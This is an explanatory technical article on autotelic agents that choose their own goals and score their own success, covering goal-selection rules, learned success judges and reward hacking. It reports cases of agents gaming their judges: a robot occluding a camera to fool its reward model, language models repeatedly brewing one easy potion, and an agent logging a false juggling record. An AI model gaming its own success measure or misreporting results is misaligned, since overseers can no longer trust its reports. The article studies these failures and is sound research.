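# Agents that choose their own goals and judge their own success: how self-scoring fails

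## Agents that set their own goals and score themselves

*Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models* (Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues, 2023) describes LMA3, a software agent placed in a text-only simulated kitchen with seven pieces of furniture, four tools and seven ingredients. In each episode the agent has 25 moves to pick things up, open containers, cut, cook and combine. Nobody gives it a task. Instead, it sends a language model (ChatGPT, in these experiments) a transcript of its previous episode and a list of things it has managed before. The model returns a new goal, such as serving a roasted, sliced yellow potato with a fried, diced green apple, and breaks it down into steps the agent already knows. After the agent carries out the steps, the same model reads the new transcript and judges whether the agent achieved the goal and, if so, at which move. The agent learns from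 each yes as a success, and during training neither a person nor the simulator checks the model's verdict.

LMA3 is an autotelic agent, from the Greek *auto* (self) and *telos* (end or goal): it generates its own goals, pursues them and computes its own reward for reaching them. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2022) proposed the term for artificial agents in their survey *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*. They apply it more loosely, to any system that at least selects its own goals. The simplest such agents take their goal descriptions and success tests from engineers, and the most advanced learn both. Whether a system is autotelic also depends on which components count as part of the agent. Agent57, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, chooses at the start of each episode how to weigh external rewards against a bonus for exploration. Its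 designers never mention goals, but Colas and colleagues count it as autotelic if the mechanism that makes this choice is treated as part of the agent.

The survey builds on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. At each step $t$, the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action using its policy, the rule that turns states into actions. A reward function then returns a number, the reward $r_t$. Training adjusts the policy to increase the weighted sum of rewards over an episode, $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ (at most 1) gives later rewards less weight.

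Most people think of a goal as a description: slice the potato. Colas and colleagues define it in their survey as a pair,

$$g = (z_g, R_g),$$

where $z_g$ is a compact description of the goal and $R_g$ is a goal-achievement function, which measures progress towards it. In a maze, $z_g$ might be a pair of coordinates, and $R_g$ might return 1 when the agent stands within some small distance $\epsilon$ of them and 0 otherwise. In LMA3's kitchen $z_g$ is an English phrase and $R_g$ is the language model's verdict. Whatever plays the part of $R_g$ is the agent's success judge. The definition has a consequence that is easy to miss. If the judge passes a roasted potato as a sliced one, then for the purposes of learning the goal *is* "slice or roast the potato", whatever the phrase in $z_g$ may be.

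### The training loop

The survey describes the operation of an autotelic agent as a single algorithm that repeats the following steps. The agent has some influence over its own score at almost every step.

1. **Choose a goal.** A goal selector looks at the starting state and draws a goal from the goal space, the collection of goals that the agent can represent. A selector that keeps drawing easy goals will keep the score high.
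2. **Act.** The agent runs its policy with that goal as an extra input and stores what happened. Getting better at this is the honest way to raise the score. But actions can also change what the judge sees: Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, cite a robot that placed itself between the camera and the object it was supposed to grasp, which tricked the reward model.
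3. **Relabel.** The agent goes back over stored experience and attaches new goals to it, typically ones that the experience happens to satisfy. Here it influences which goals a given stretch of behaviour counts towards.
4. **Compute the reward.** The agent's own judge returns its verdict on each pairing of experience and goal. This verdict is the score.
5. **Update the policy.** Reinforcement learning makes rewarded behaviour more frequent. The update leaves the judge alone, but it multiplies whatever the judge has passed, mistakes included.
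6. **Update the goal space.** The agent revises which goals exist and how it encodes them. If the new encoding maps two different situations to the same point, a judge that measures distance between encodings can no longer tell them apart.
7. **Update the judge.** The agent revises $R_g$ itself, and with it the standard that every later attempt has to meet.
8. **Update the selector.** The agent changes how often it draws each goal, commonly on the basis of its recent success rates, which came from the judge in step 4.

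Hindsight relabelling lets an agent learn from a failed attempt by storing the attempt under the goal the agent actually reached. If an agent sets out for the north corner of a room and ends up in the east corner, it has failed, but its path still shows how to reach the east corner. Relabelling is therefore mostly legitimate, even though it looks like cheating. According to the survey, it dramatically increases how much an agent learns from each attempt.

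A new label made of coordinates can hardly be wrong, because it only records where the agent went, but a label in words requires a judgement about what the agent achieved. After each episode, LMA3 prompts its language model for up to ten descriptions of goals that the agent achieved, with the step at which each came true. The model then checks these descriptions under a different prompt, because the first pass may include things that didn't happen. One of the worked examples that Colas and colleagues put into the relabelling prompt contains a small mistake of this kind. The player slices a bell pepper at step 52 and roasts an onion at step 53, but the sample answer includes "cook an onion first then cut a bell pepper", which reverses the order.

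Step 5 doesn't have to involve training a neural network. *Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (Zhang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes RATs, a team of language-model agents that invents practice tasks for a robot, writes code to carry them out, and saves pieces of the successful code in a library of skills. A saved skill starts as "experimental" and becomes "verified" after at least three uses with a success rate of at least one half. During play, that rate depends on the system's own verdicts, so a lenient judge would fill the library with unreliable code marked "verified".

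In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent only acts and updates its policy. An engineer writes the reward function, and the agent receives the rewards without access to the function itself. Even when engineers train one agent on many goals, they normally list the goals and supply the reward for each. In a maze, for example, the goal may be any location, but engineers fix the distance formula and the threshold that determine whether the agent has reached it. Such an agent can still exploit a badly written reward, but it cannot rewrite the reward or choose an easier goal.

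### True success and self-scored success

Self-scored success is the share of attempts that the agent's own judge passes. True success is the share that really met the goal. The difference between them has two sources: false positives, where the judge passes a failed attempt, and false negatives, where it fails a good one. So

$$\text{self-scored} - \text{true} = \text{share of false positives} - \text{share of false negatives},$$

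with both shares taken over all attempts. The two kinds of error can cancel. Suppose a judge gets one verdict in ten wrong in each direction (LMA3's judge erred about 9% of the time each way, by its designers' estimate). If the agent truly succeeds in 500 of 1,000 attempts, the judge passes 450 of those and 50 of the failures. Self-scored success is 50%, exactly right, although 100 verdicts are wrong. Now let the same agent turn to much harder goals and truly succeed 10 times in 1,000. The judge passes 9 of the successes and 99 of the failures, so the agent reports 10.8% against a true 1%, and 11 in every 12 of its recorded successes never happened. The judge hasn't become any worse. An agent that moves on to harder goals, as designers want it to, can open up a gap merely by doing so.

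Finding the true figure requires another way of examining the attempt, which the agent occasionally supplies itself. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) left coding assistants in control of a body on a simulated island for thirty hours without any task. One assistant celebrated a "50-cycle juggling marathon", then audited the record, noticed that the cycles had been too quick for real catches, and found that the cube had never flown. It cancelled the record and tried again under stricter criteria. This is encouraging, but it is a single episode and doesn't show how many false records survive because no agent rechecks them.

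One complication is that some self-set goals are too vague for success to be a plain matter of fact. LMA3 generated the goal "waste food", and whether it succeeded depends partly on how a person reads the phrase. Its designers used human labels as the truth when they tested the judge. Another complication is that an agent can have a gap of zero and still achieve nothing. An agent that opens the same fridge ten thousand times and correctly records ten thousand successes has pursued a degenerate goal, one that scores well under the agent's own rules but teaches or achieves nothing.

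### Reward hacking

The gap is an instance of a more general problem. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. Skalse and colleagues gave the first formal definition of it. Take a true reward function and a proxy, the imperfect stand-in that the agent actually optimises, and let $J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$ and $J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)$ be the totals that a policy $\pi$ can expect under each. The pair is *hackable* if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

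$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

Moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then looks like an improvement but lowers the true reward. The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each with a true value of 1. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although their true values are 1 and 2. A proxy that rewards both the attic and the bedroom is safe, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy while having a lower true value.

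Safe pairs are rare, however. Skalse and colleagues prove that if every policy is allowed, including those that act at random, a pair is hackable unless one of the rewards is constant or the two rank all policies identically. This result is less damning for imperfect judges than it sounds, because a pair counts as hackable if a bad swap exists anywhere, even one that training may never find. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) likewise objects that a pair can be hackable without the trained policy doing harm. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) suggests a more practical threshold, under which an agent is reward hacking when optimising the proxy leaves it with less true reward than some baseline policy. In its example, a fleet of autonomous cars is rewarded for average traffic speed and blocks the motorway's on-ramps, so the motorway flows while cars on the ramps stand still. By the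 true reward, this is worse than typical human driving.

A third formulation fits self-scoring most closely. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) defines a reward gap for each state and action as the proxy reward minus the true reward. If the judge returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the gap is +1 for each false positive and −1 for each false negative. The average gap over all attempts is the self-scored success rate minus the true success rate.

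When the agent itself produces the proxy, the problem becomes self-reward hacking. The formal results apply only partly here because they compare two fixed reward functions. An autotelic agent may revise its goals and its judge, so a judge that was once safe to optimise can become unsafe without outside interference. Skalse and colleagues treat tampering with the process that generates the reward as a special case of reward hacking. Such tampering normally requires an agent to gain access to a sensor or a memory register, but an agent that updates its own judge has access to the reward process by design.

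### Why build such agents

Researchers accept the risk because nobody can write down everything an agent might usefully learn. Children acquire skills that no one assigned them, and the survey takes this open-ended learning as its model. The LMA3 tests used 69 handwritten kitchen goals, while the agent produced thousands of goal descriptions of its own. The argument is more practical for robots, which receive their tasks after training.

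Practice at self-set goals seems to help. Zhang and colleagues let RATs play for 50 rounds and then tested it on held-out robot tasks from two benchmarks. Its average success was 43.8% on one and 38.0% on the other, compared with 23.2% and 21.0% without play. Part of the gain comes from better execution at test time. In a comparison that changed only the stored skills, play at randomly sampled tasks raised success on the first benchmark from 23.2% to 24.7%, while play at tasks chosen for novelty and moderate difficulty raised it to 32.3%. Cloos and colleagues also gave their thirty-hour agents tasks with measurable outcomes. The experienced agents got an average of 10.3 objects onto the island's highest point, compared with 3.5 for newcomers. Six of them had discovered that a block flies much higher when thrown in mid-jump, which the designers did not know their simulator allowed.

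All these figures count as evidence of learning because they come from tests that the experimenters set. The same tests also revealed damage. Two of the experienced island agents built shorter towers than any newcomer did. Another weak builder had a false note in its memory that placing blocks does not stack them reliably. It built taller towers once the researchers erased the note.

### Four kinds of judge

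The simplest success judge is a formula that an engineer wrote, such as the distance threshold in the maze. An agent may find ways to satisfy it emptily, but the formula does not move. Four other kinds bring more of the verdict inside the agent:

- A learned detector is a model, trained on the agent's own experience, that classifies situations as successes or measures how close they come to the goal.
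- A language-model judge reads a transcript, or looks at images, and returns a verdict in words, as in LMA3's kitchen.
- A written test is a program that the agent produces along with the task: when RATs sets itself the task of putting butter on a plate, the same file that describes the task also states the condition, butter on plate, that the simulator will check.
- Agreement is a vote, in which a model answers the same question many times and treats its most frequent answer as the correct one.

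## How the goal-selection rule can favour trivial, random or misjudged goals

If an agent's training rewards only self-scored success, no choice of goals gets a higher reward than a trivial one. An agent that opens the same fridge ten thousand times is therefore doing what its training rewards.

Suppose engineers train both the goal selector and the policy to maximise expected self-scored success. Let $p(g)$ be the probability that the selector draws goal $g$, and let $S(\pi,g)$ be the probability that the judge passes an attempt at $g$ by the policy $\pi$. The objective is

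$$J(p,\pi)=\sum_g p(g)\,S(\pi,g).$$

$J$ is an average of probabilities, so it cannot exceed 1. The set of goals may include one that the starting state already satisfies, such as "the fridge is closed" in a kitchen where every episode begins with a closed fridge. A policy that stands still meets this goal every time. If the selector always chooses this goal, $J=1$, and no other combination of goals and behaviour can score higher.

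Other agents can also score 1, such as one that has fully mastered a difficult recipe and cooks nothing else. But discounting breaks the tie in favour of the closed fridge. If success at step $t$ earns $\gamma^t$ and $\gamma=0.99$, a goal that takes ten moves is worth about 0.90, while the closed fridge is worth 1 because that goal is met at step 0.

Training also tends to drop hard goals before the agent can learn them. Suppose the selector holds a number $\theta_g$ for each goal and turns these numbers into probabilities with the usual softmax formula. The gradient is then

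$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_g}=p(g)\,\big[S(\pi,g)-J\big].$$

The rule raises a goal's probability of being chosen if its pass rate is above the current average and lowers it otherwise. A goal that the agent hasn't learned yet starts with a pass rate near zero, so the agent chooses it less often, practises it less, and its pass rate falls further behind those of the other goals.

One way out is to measure success over goals that the agent doesn't choose. In *MAGELLAN*, Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) define the aim as average success over goals drawn uniformly from a fixed space. The best selector is the one that leaves the policy with the highest average when training ends. In a space of 25,000 goals, the closed fridge would contribute at most 0.004 percentage points to that average. This aim is hard to optimise directly, because evaluating a selector takes a complete training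 run. Designers therefore usually give the selector a proxy objective based on recent performance, as Colas and colleagues explain, but agents can hack that proxy too.

### Four selection rules

The simplest rule, uniform sampling, draws each of the $|G|$ goals with probability $1/|G|$. It ignores performance, so a false success rate can't influence it. However, it wastes practice on goals that are impossible or already mastered, and a large space may contain many of these. It also offers little protection if the agent writes the list of goals, because a list of trivial goals leaves only trivial goals to draw.

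A second rule favours goals of intermediate difficulty. If $s$ is the agent's current success rate on a goal, a simple version gives the goal the priority

$$s(1-s),$$

which is 0 when the agent always fails or always succeeds and reaches its maximum of 0.25 at $s=0.5$. The systems that Colas and colleagues review use several variants. GoalGAN trains a generative network to propose goals whose success rates fall within a middle band. Another method looks for goals on which several estimates of the agent's prospects disagree. Some systems in which one model sets tasks for another likewise reward the first for the second's uncertainty. The hope in each case is that a goal the agent sometimes reaches is one it is about to learn.

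A third rule tries to measure the learning itself. Ideally, the learning progress on a goal would be the improvement that the next $k$ practice episodes will bring. Nobody can observe that in advance, so most systems look backwards and use

$$\text{ALP}(g)=\big|\,s_{\text{now}}(g)-s_{\text{before}}(g)\,\big|.$$

Absolute learning progress (ALP) counts a fall in success rate as much as a rise, so the agent returns to goals it is forgetting. The selector commonly draws goals in proportion to their ALP and reserves a share of draws for uniform exploration, to detect progress on goals it has rarely selected.

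The fourth rule, novelty, favours outcomes that the agent has seldom reached. If $n(g)$ counts how often it has reached $g$, a simple version sets

$$p(g)\propto \frac{1}{n(g)}$$

for goals reached at least once. In continuous spaces a learned density model replaces the count. This rule has no direct use for success rates, and it has its own trivial solution: an agent can reach a stream of different outcomes that all take the same skill, or no skill. One system in the survey therefore adds a preference for areas of the goal space that the agent can control.

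A related family of methods builds control into the objective by maximising the mutual information between goals $Z$ and the states $S$ that the agent reaches:

$$I(Z,S)=H(Z)-H(Z\mid S).$$

The first term is large when the agent pursues many different goals, and the second is small when an observer could tell from the resulting states which goal the agent had. A hundred goals that are all satisfied by standing still would do well on the first term but badly on the second, because the states would be the same whichever goal the agent picked.

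### Five invented goals

Each goal-selection rule that uses success rates can go wrong, as an invented example shows. An agent practises each of its five goals for a while, and its own judge reports its success rate on each one before and after.

| Goal | Before | After | What is really happening | $s(1-s)$ | ALP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 1.00 | Already satisfied at the start | 0 | 0 |
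| B | 0.45 | 0.55 | The agent is learning | 0.2475 | 0.10 |
| C | 0 | 0 | Impossible | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.50 | 0.50 | A coin flip decides | 0.25 | 0 |
| E | 0.20 | 0.60 | Never met, but a faulty judge passes it more and more often | 0.24 | 0.40 |

An agent that maximises success picks A. An agent that seeks intermediate difficulty, judged by the latest success rates, picks D, and one that seeks learning progress picks E. None of them picks B, the only goal where practice helps.

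The failures are not equally bad, because most selectors sample goals instead of always taking the top one. Under intermediate difficulty, D scores only slightly higher than B, and sampling in proportion to $s(1-s)$ would give B, D and E about a third of the practice each. Sampling in proportion to ALP would give E 80% and B 20%. Uniform sampling would also give B 20%, so measuring progress does not get B any extra practice.

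An accurate judge would fully fix selection by learning progress, because it would report 0 and 0 for E, leaving B as the only goal with any progress. Selection by intermediate difficulty would still pick D, because $s(1-s)$ is the variance of a pass-or-fail outcome and does not depend on the source of that variance. Colas and colleagues make the same criticism, noting that the agent may succeed half the time because it is halfway to mastering a goal, or because the environment makes the goal impossible half the time.

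Another method in the survey screens out goals whose outcome is random by comparing the agent with a control policy. It keeps a goal only if the agent rarely scores high on it, the agent is likely to outscore the control policy, and the control policy does poorly. A goal that depends on a coin flip fails this test because skill gives the agent no advantage. A misjudged goal could still pass, since an agent that has learned to fool its judge will outscore a control policy that hasn't.

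Learning progress can tolerate a bad judge if the judge is bad in a steady way. Let $t$ be the true success rate, $f$ the share of failures that the judge passes, and $m$ the share of successes that it misses. The reported rate is

$$s=t(1-m)+(1-t)f.$$

If $f$ and $m$ stay fixed, a change in true success of $\Delta t$ produces a reported change of $(1-m-f)\,\Delta t$. If the judge errs one time in ten in each direction, measured learning progress is 80% of its true size for every goal, so the ranking of the goals doesn't change. In E, however, $f$ has risen from 0.2 to 0.6. This can happen even if the judge stays the same, because training the policy also reinforces failures that the judge wrongly passes, so more of the agent's failures come to resemble the ones that pass. A selector that follows learning progress then gives the agent more practice at producing such failures.

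The agent does eventually stop favouring E. Once the judge passes nearly every attempt, the reported rate stops rising, ALP falls to zero, and the agent moves on with E recorded as a mastered skill. One rule in the survey multiplies learning progress by $(1-s)$ to favour goals on which the agent is still weak. This would make the agent leave E sooner near the end, but at the stage in the table E would still score higher than B, at 0.16 to 0.045.

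Measurement error can also lead the agent to select D. Suppose the agent estimates each of its two success rates from 50 attempts. For a fair coin, the difference between the two estimates has a standard deviation of 0.1, and its absolute value averages about 0.08, close to B's real progress of 0.10. Taking the absolute value makes luck in either direction look like progress, so the agent needs far more than 50 attempts per estimate to distinguish B from D reliably. A and C don't have this problem, because their outcomes never vary.

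### The noisy television

Goal D is a version of an older problem in research on artificial curiosity. Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) trace its history in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*. Designers rewarded early curious agents for surprise, measured as the error in an agent's predictions of what it would observe next. This works well in a predictable world, where the agent masters one thing, stops being surprised by it and moves on. But if the room contains a television showing static, the agent may never leave, because each frame is random, so its predictions never improve and it keeps getting rewarded.

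The remedy was to reward the reduction in error instead of the error itself. Static then earns no reward, since the agent gets no better at predicting it. Researchers developed this idea for predictions in the 1990s, and from 2007 some of them applied it to competence at goals, which gave the third selection rule above. Predictions are scored against the next observation, normally without the agent's involvement, whereas an autotelic agent's competence is whatever its judge reports. Learning progress still protects against static when applied to goals, but E can arise much more easily when the agent also judges its own success.

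Amayuelas and colleagues raise a related objection to a more recent practice. Some training methods give a language model a "curiosity" bonus for producing text that the model itself finds improbable. They argue that this signal doesn't count as curiosity, because a model's uncertainty about its own output may have nothing to do with what it knows about the world. The model can therefore earn the bonus with noise it generates itself. They propose reserving the word "curious" for agents that predict how the environment will respond, improve those predictions through interaction, keep the improvement, and choose actions for what they expect to learn. Their position paper tests no such agent.

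### MAGELLAN

To track learning progress, an agent needs both a recent and an older success rate for every goal. Measuring these rates by trying each goal is easy when there are five but impractical when there are millions. Gaven and colleagues built MAGELLAN, in which a language-model agent learns to predict its own competence, so that it can estimate the rates without trying every goal.

They tested it in Little-Zoo, a text world containing furniture, plants, herbivores and carnivores. A goal combines an instruction with a set of objects in the scene. To grasp an object, the agent walks to it and picks it up. To grow a lion, it must take water to a seed, feed the grown plant to a baby herbivore, and feed the grown herbivore to the baby lion. This takes at least ten of its fifteen allowed actions. "Grow lion" is impossible if the scene has no water, and the agent has to work that out for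 itself. Of the roughly 19.5 million combinations, 92% are impossible.

The agent is a small language model, Flan-T5, with 248 million parameters. The researchers trained two separate sets of add-on weights for it, one to act and one to predict success. The predictor reads the goal and the scene and outputs a probability of success. It learns from the outcomes of the 5,000 most recent episodes, and the system stores a copy of its weights at each update, up to 100 copies. The estimated learning progress on a goal is the absolute difference between the predictions of the newest and oldest copies. Because the copies can predict success on goals the agent has never tried, practice at growing one plant also updates the estimates for similar plants. The selector draws some goals uniformly at random and the rest in proportion to these estimates, with the uniform share falling from 100% to 20%.

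The main experiment used 25,000 goals, of which 80% were impossible, 16% involved grasping, 3.2% growing plants, 0.7% herbivores and 0.1% carnivores. Each method trained the agent for 500,000 episodes, with eight repetitions. Uniform sampling would devote about 400,000 episodes to impossible goals and 500 to carnivores. MAGELLAN was the only method without expert help that reached 90% success in every category. A simpler learning-progress method that kept a separate record for each goal never mastered carnivores. Practising all goals equally would give each only 20 attempts, too few for a useful estimate, and the method kept returning to goals it had already met.

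A version with expert help, in which the researchers sorted the goals into families in advance, learned faster than MAGELLAN. They put all the impossible goals in one group, so the selector could dismiss them together, whereas MAGELLAN had to discover which goals were impossible. Even at the end of training, MAGELLAN drew a fifth of its goals uniformly at random. Since 80% of the goals were impossible, it would have spent at least 16% of its episodes on them. The researchers had already made the task easier by reducing the impossible share from 92%, because exploration in the original mixture was too slow for their computing budget.

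MAGELLAN's self-assessments were fairly accurate. On goals held out of training, its predicted success differed from the observed rate by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.53 for the separate records and 0.09 for the expert groups. But an agent can predict its success accurately without having learned to achieve its goals. The separate records did best in only one category, unseen carnivore goals, where they predicted zero success and had an error of 0.00 because the agent never learned to grow carnivores. MAGELLAN's error was 0.30 on these goals, which its agent was learning.

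The predictor can also treat a learnable goal as impossible. In one variant, the acting and predicting parts shared their add-on weights. That agent never mastered carnivores, and its predictor grouped them with the impossible goals. Such an error can sustain itself. If a goal's predicted success rate stays at zero, it shows no progress, so the agent practises it only when it comes up in the uniform draws.

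The limits of this test matter more for self-scoring than its results. Little-Zoo is deterministic and checks whether the agent has met a goal, so it contains no goals like D or E, though it has plenty like C. MAGELLAN shows that learning progress can guide an agent through a large number of impossible goals when the success signal is accurate. If the judge were faulty, the predictor would learn to count the judge's mistakes as competence, and because it generalises, false progress on one goal could spread to all similar goals. Gaven and colleagues advise against extending their findings to open-ended learning in the real world.

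### What language models choose when left free

Many newer agents select goals by asking a language model what to try next instead of using a formula. This assumes that the model has absorbed a human sense of what is interesting. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, using a game that 175 people had already played.

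The player is an apprentice alchemist who can brew six potions. Each potion has a fixed, secret recipe of two or four ingredients in a particular order. On every turn the player chooses a potion, then the ingredients, and learns whether the brew worked. After a short practice with assigned potions, the player gets 144 turns of free choice and then a surprise test on all six. Nobody told the human players about the test or paid them for learning recipes, so any learning beyond their first success was largely for its own sake.

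Five models played a text version of the game 50 times each. The study measured the variety of their choices using entropy, $-\sum_g p(g)\ln p(g)$, which is 0 for a player who always brews the same potion and about 1.79 for one who brews all six equally often. The table gives averages. GPT-5.4 played separately, through a web page like the one the people used.

| Player | Repeats the previous potion | Entropy | Chooses a two-ingredient potion | Success during free choice | Success on the test |
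|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 54% | 1.67 | 61% | 40% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53% | 1.51 | 62% | 70% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 93% | 0.12 | 93% | 87% | 22% |
| Qwen3 32B | 94% | 0.20 | 88% | 68% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 0.12 | 62% | 7% | 16% |
| Centaur | 35% | 1.41 | 63% | 26% | 17% |
| GPT-5.4 (web page) | 84% | 0.30 | 93% | 27% | 18% |

GPT-5 behaved much like the success-maximising agent at the start of this section. It typically found the recipe for one easy potion and brewed it until the turns ran out. Its success rate was more than twice the human one, but its median test score was only 17%, or one potion in six. Qwen3 32B did much the same. Molinaro and colleagues call this reward hacking. Whether or not that label fits, the choice of goals was degenerate, because the successes were real but the model learned nothing from them after the first few. Neither the models nor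 the people had been asked to learn all six recipes, but most of the people explored anyway.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was just as repetitive and almost always failed. A two-ingredient recipe has only 12 possible orders, so a player who worked through them would soon find the right one. Claude's success rate of 7% was close to what guessing would give. Its favourite potion was the first on the menu in every run, which suggests that the choice had little to do with the potion itself. Claude's choices were narrow, but they were not degenerate because its score was low. When the researchers replaced potions with acrobatic moves, Claude's success rate during free choice rose to 45%, although it still repeated the previous goal 96% of the time.

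Gemini 2.5 Pro moved between potions about as often as people did and learned nearly all the recipes, so language models don't inevitably repeat themselves or favour easy goals. But its runs still differed from one another less than people do.

Asking the models to reason step by step didn't reliably help. With reasoning, GPT-5 succeeded on 99% of its free turns and its choices varied even less than before (entropy 0.04), although its test score rose to 32%. Qwen3 32B became less repetitive, and its test score doubled to 38%. Telling models to act like the student participants changed little. GPT-5.4, a newer model than GPT-5, tended to repeat the same potion and ingredients whether or not they had worked. That run used a different interface, so we can't tell from it whether newer models choose better or worse.

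The potion game offers six goals and 144 turns. The thirty-hour island experiment by Cloos and colleagues sets no list of goals, and its agents' choices were much more varied. Thirteen copies of an agent built on Claude Opus 4.7 started from identical conditions. They climbed, built towers, spelled words in cubes, staged basketball and bowling, and tested the physics of their world. Many activities grew harder over time. One agent began with a simple game of throw and catch, then made a series of versions with greater heights, timing rules and several objects. Another set out to place a cube on each of the island's eleven mesas in a single session. An agent that cared only about its success rate would have had no reason to do any of this.

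The variety was partly prompted, however. A file in each agent's workspace described the agent as curious, easily bored and interested in learning, which is in effect a selection rule written in English. The model mattered too. A language-model judge scored the agents' first ten hours for four signs of play, such as inventing rules and repeating an activity with variations. On each sign, the Opus agents' total score was about five times that of agents built on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

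Some agents still settled into narrow habits. The one that had invented bowling and discovered the mid-jump throw spent the second half of its thirty hours laying a new pattern on the ground every hour, first a sundial, a star and an octagon, then constellations. Another, agent 12, drew figures in 25 consecutive sessions. At the start of a session it reviewed the list of what it had made and chose a shape that was missing, so it followed a novelty rule of its own. Each figure had a new name, but nearly all of them exercised the same ability to put cubes in chosen places.

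Agent 12's choice of goals was narrow but not degenerate, since the butterfly and the sailboat really were there on the ground, and making them took some planning. But its narrow focus left other actions untried. The other twelve agents all recorded how to combine a jump with a move to get onto the island's raised platforms, but Agent 12 never did. It never stepped onto a platform in thirty hours or in the later tests, even to get objects onto the island's highest point.

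## Goal spaces and success detectors learned from the agent's own experience

The alchemist's game came with six potions and a program that contained every recipe, but a robot with only a camera starts without a list of goals or a formula for success. In the late 2010s, researchers began to build agents that learn both their goals and how to recognize success from what they have seen and done. Some choose images to recreate, others invent skills that a classifier can tell apart, and others pursue goals described in sentences.

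### Pictures as goals

*Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals* (Nair, Pong and colleagues, 2018) describes RIG, a method that lets a robot arm practise on goals of its own from camera images alone. The arm first moves at random and stores what the camera sees. A variational autoencoder then learns to compress the images. Its encoder turns an image $s$ into a short list of numbers $z$, the image's code, and its decoder rebuilds the image from the code. Training maximises

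$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(s\mid z)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid s)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second in effect penalizes the information the code carries about the image, with a weight set by $\beta$.

To choose a goal, the agent draws a code $z_g$ from a bell curve fitted to the codes of past images. After each move it encodes the new image and computes its own reward,

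$$r=-\lVert e(s)-z_g\rVert,$$

where $e(s)$ is the code of the current image. The best possible reward is 0, when the two codes match. The same encoder therefore defines which goals exist and decides how close the agent has come to them.

Comparing raw pixels is simpler but works badly, because once a small puck has moved by more than its own width, moving it further barely changes the pixel difference. The agent therefore can't tell a near miss from a large one. In the simulated pushing task, it learned faster when it used the distance between codes.

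A code can leave things out, though. Suppose the camera sees an arm and a puck, but the code records only the arm's position $a$, so that $e(s)=h(a)$. The reward becomes

$$r=-\lVert h(a)-h(a_g)\rVert,$$

which is 0 whenever the arm is in the right place, wherever the puck may be. During practice nothing looks wrong, because the goal is itself a code and has no puck in it. The trouble shows when a person supplies a photograph with the puck on the right. The encoder drops the puck from the photograph, the agent moves its arm to the matching position without touching anything, and the judge gives full marks.

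The training objective makes small objects the most likely to be left out of the code. A puck covers few pixels, so leaving it out raises the first term only slightly and lowers the second. The code may also be very short. A later version of RIG, built for comparison in *Model-Based Visual Planning with Self-Supervised Functional Distances* (2020), used eight numbers per image. And if the arm rarely touches the puck during its random movements, the puck sits in the same spot in nearly every stored image. The decoder can then learn to draw it there without any information from the code.

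This failure follows from the formula, but Nair and colleagues didn't observe it. Their codes evidently captured the puck. In 15 trials on a real robot, the researchers measured by hand how far the puck ended up from its goal. The average was 4.5 cm for RIG and 14.9 cm for a comparison method whose reward was based on pixels. The hand measurements matter because the learning curve for this task plots the agent's own reward, which would also have risen if the code had ignored the puck.

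An agent can even perform better when trained with a learned judge than with an accurate one. In a simulated task with two pucks, RIG outperformed an agent that received the true positions of the objects. Nair and colleagues suspect that the reward based on true positions had local optima, arrangements from which any small move lowered the reward.

Codes can also include details that are irrelevant to the goal. In *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents*, Teodorescu, Yuan and colleagues (2022) point out that an agent with image goals may try to change the colour of the sky. It may also reach the garden shown in its goal image but count this as a failure because the sky is a different colour.

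### Why the goals stay close to home

RIG draws its goals from a model of what it has already seen. Suppose the door in front of a robot is open in 1% of its stored images, the model reproduces these frequencies exactly, and the robot reaches every goal it sets. Then 1% of its goals and 1% of its new images show an open door, and the proportion never changes. If the robot instead fails at half of its open-door goals and leaves the door closed, the proportion halves every round, apart from times when the robot opens the door by accident. The goal space can therefore collapse even when the success detector makes no mistakes.

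*Skew-Fit* (Pong, Dalal and colleagues, 2019) sets out to correct it, starting from the mutual-information objective $H(G)-H(G\mid S)$ for goals $G$ and reached states $S$. Learning to reach goals reduces the second term. Many earlier methods left the first term alone, so nothing pushed the agent to keep its goals varied. The most varied choice would be a uniform distribution $U$ over all valid states, but an agent that sees only images doesn't know which images are possible, and random pixels almost never show a real room.

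What the agent does have is a sample of the states it has visited, with density $p_t(s)$ in round $t$. Fitting a goal model $q$ to the uniform distribution means maximising the average of $\log q(s)$ under $U$, and the agent can rewrite that average using its own sample:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim U}[\log q(s)]=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim p_t}\!\left[\frac{U(s)}{p_t(s)}\log q(s)\right]\propto\mathbb{E}_{s\sim p_t}\!\left[\frac{1}{p_t(s)}\log q(s)\right].$$

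The last step works because $U(s)$ is the same for every valid state. So the agent should weight each stored state by $1/p_t(s)$, which makes rare states count for more. It can't compute $p_t$ exactly, since this would take an accurate model of both the world and its own policy. Skew-Fit uses the previous goal model $q_t$ as a stand-in and gives each state the weight

$$w(s)=q_t(s)^{\alpha},\qquad \alpha<0.$$

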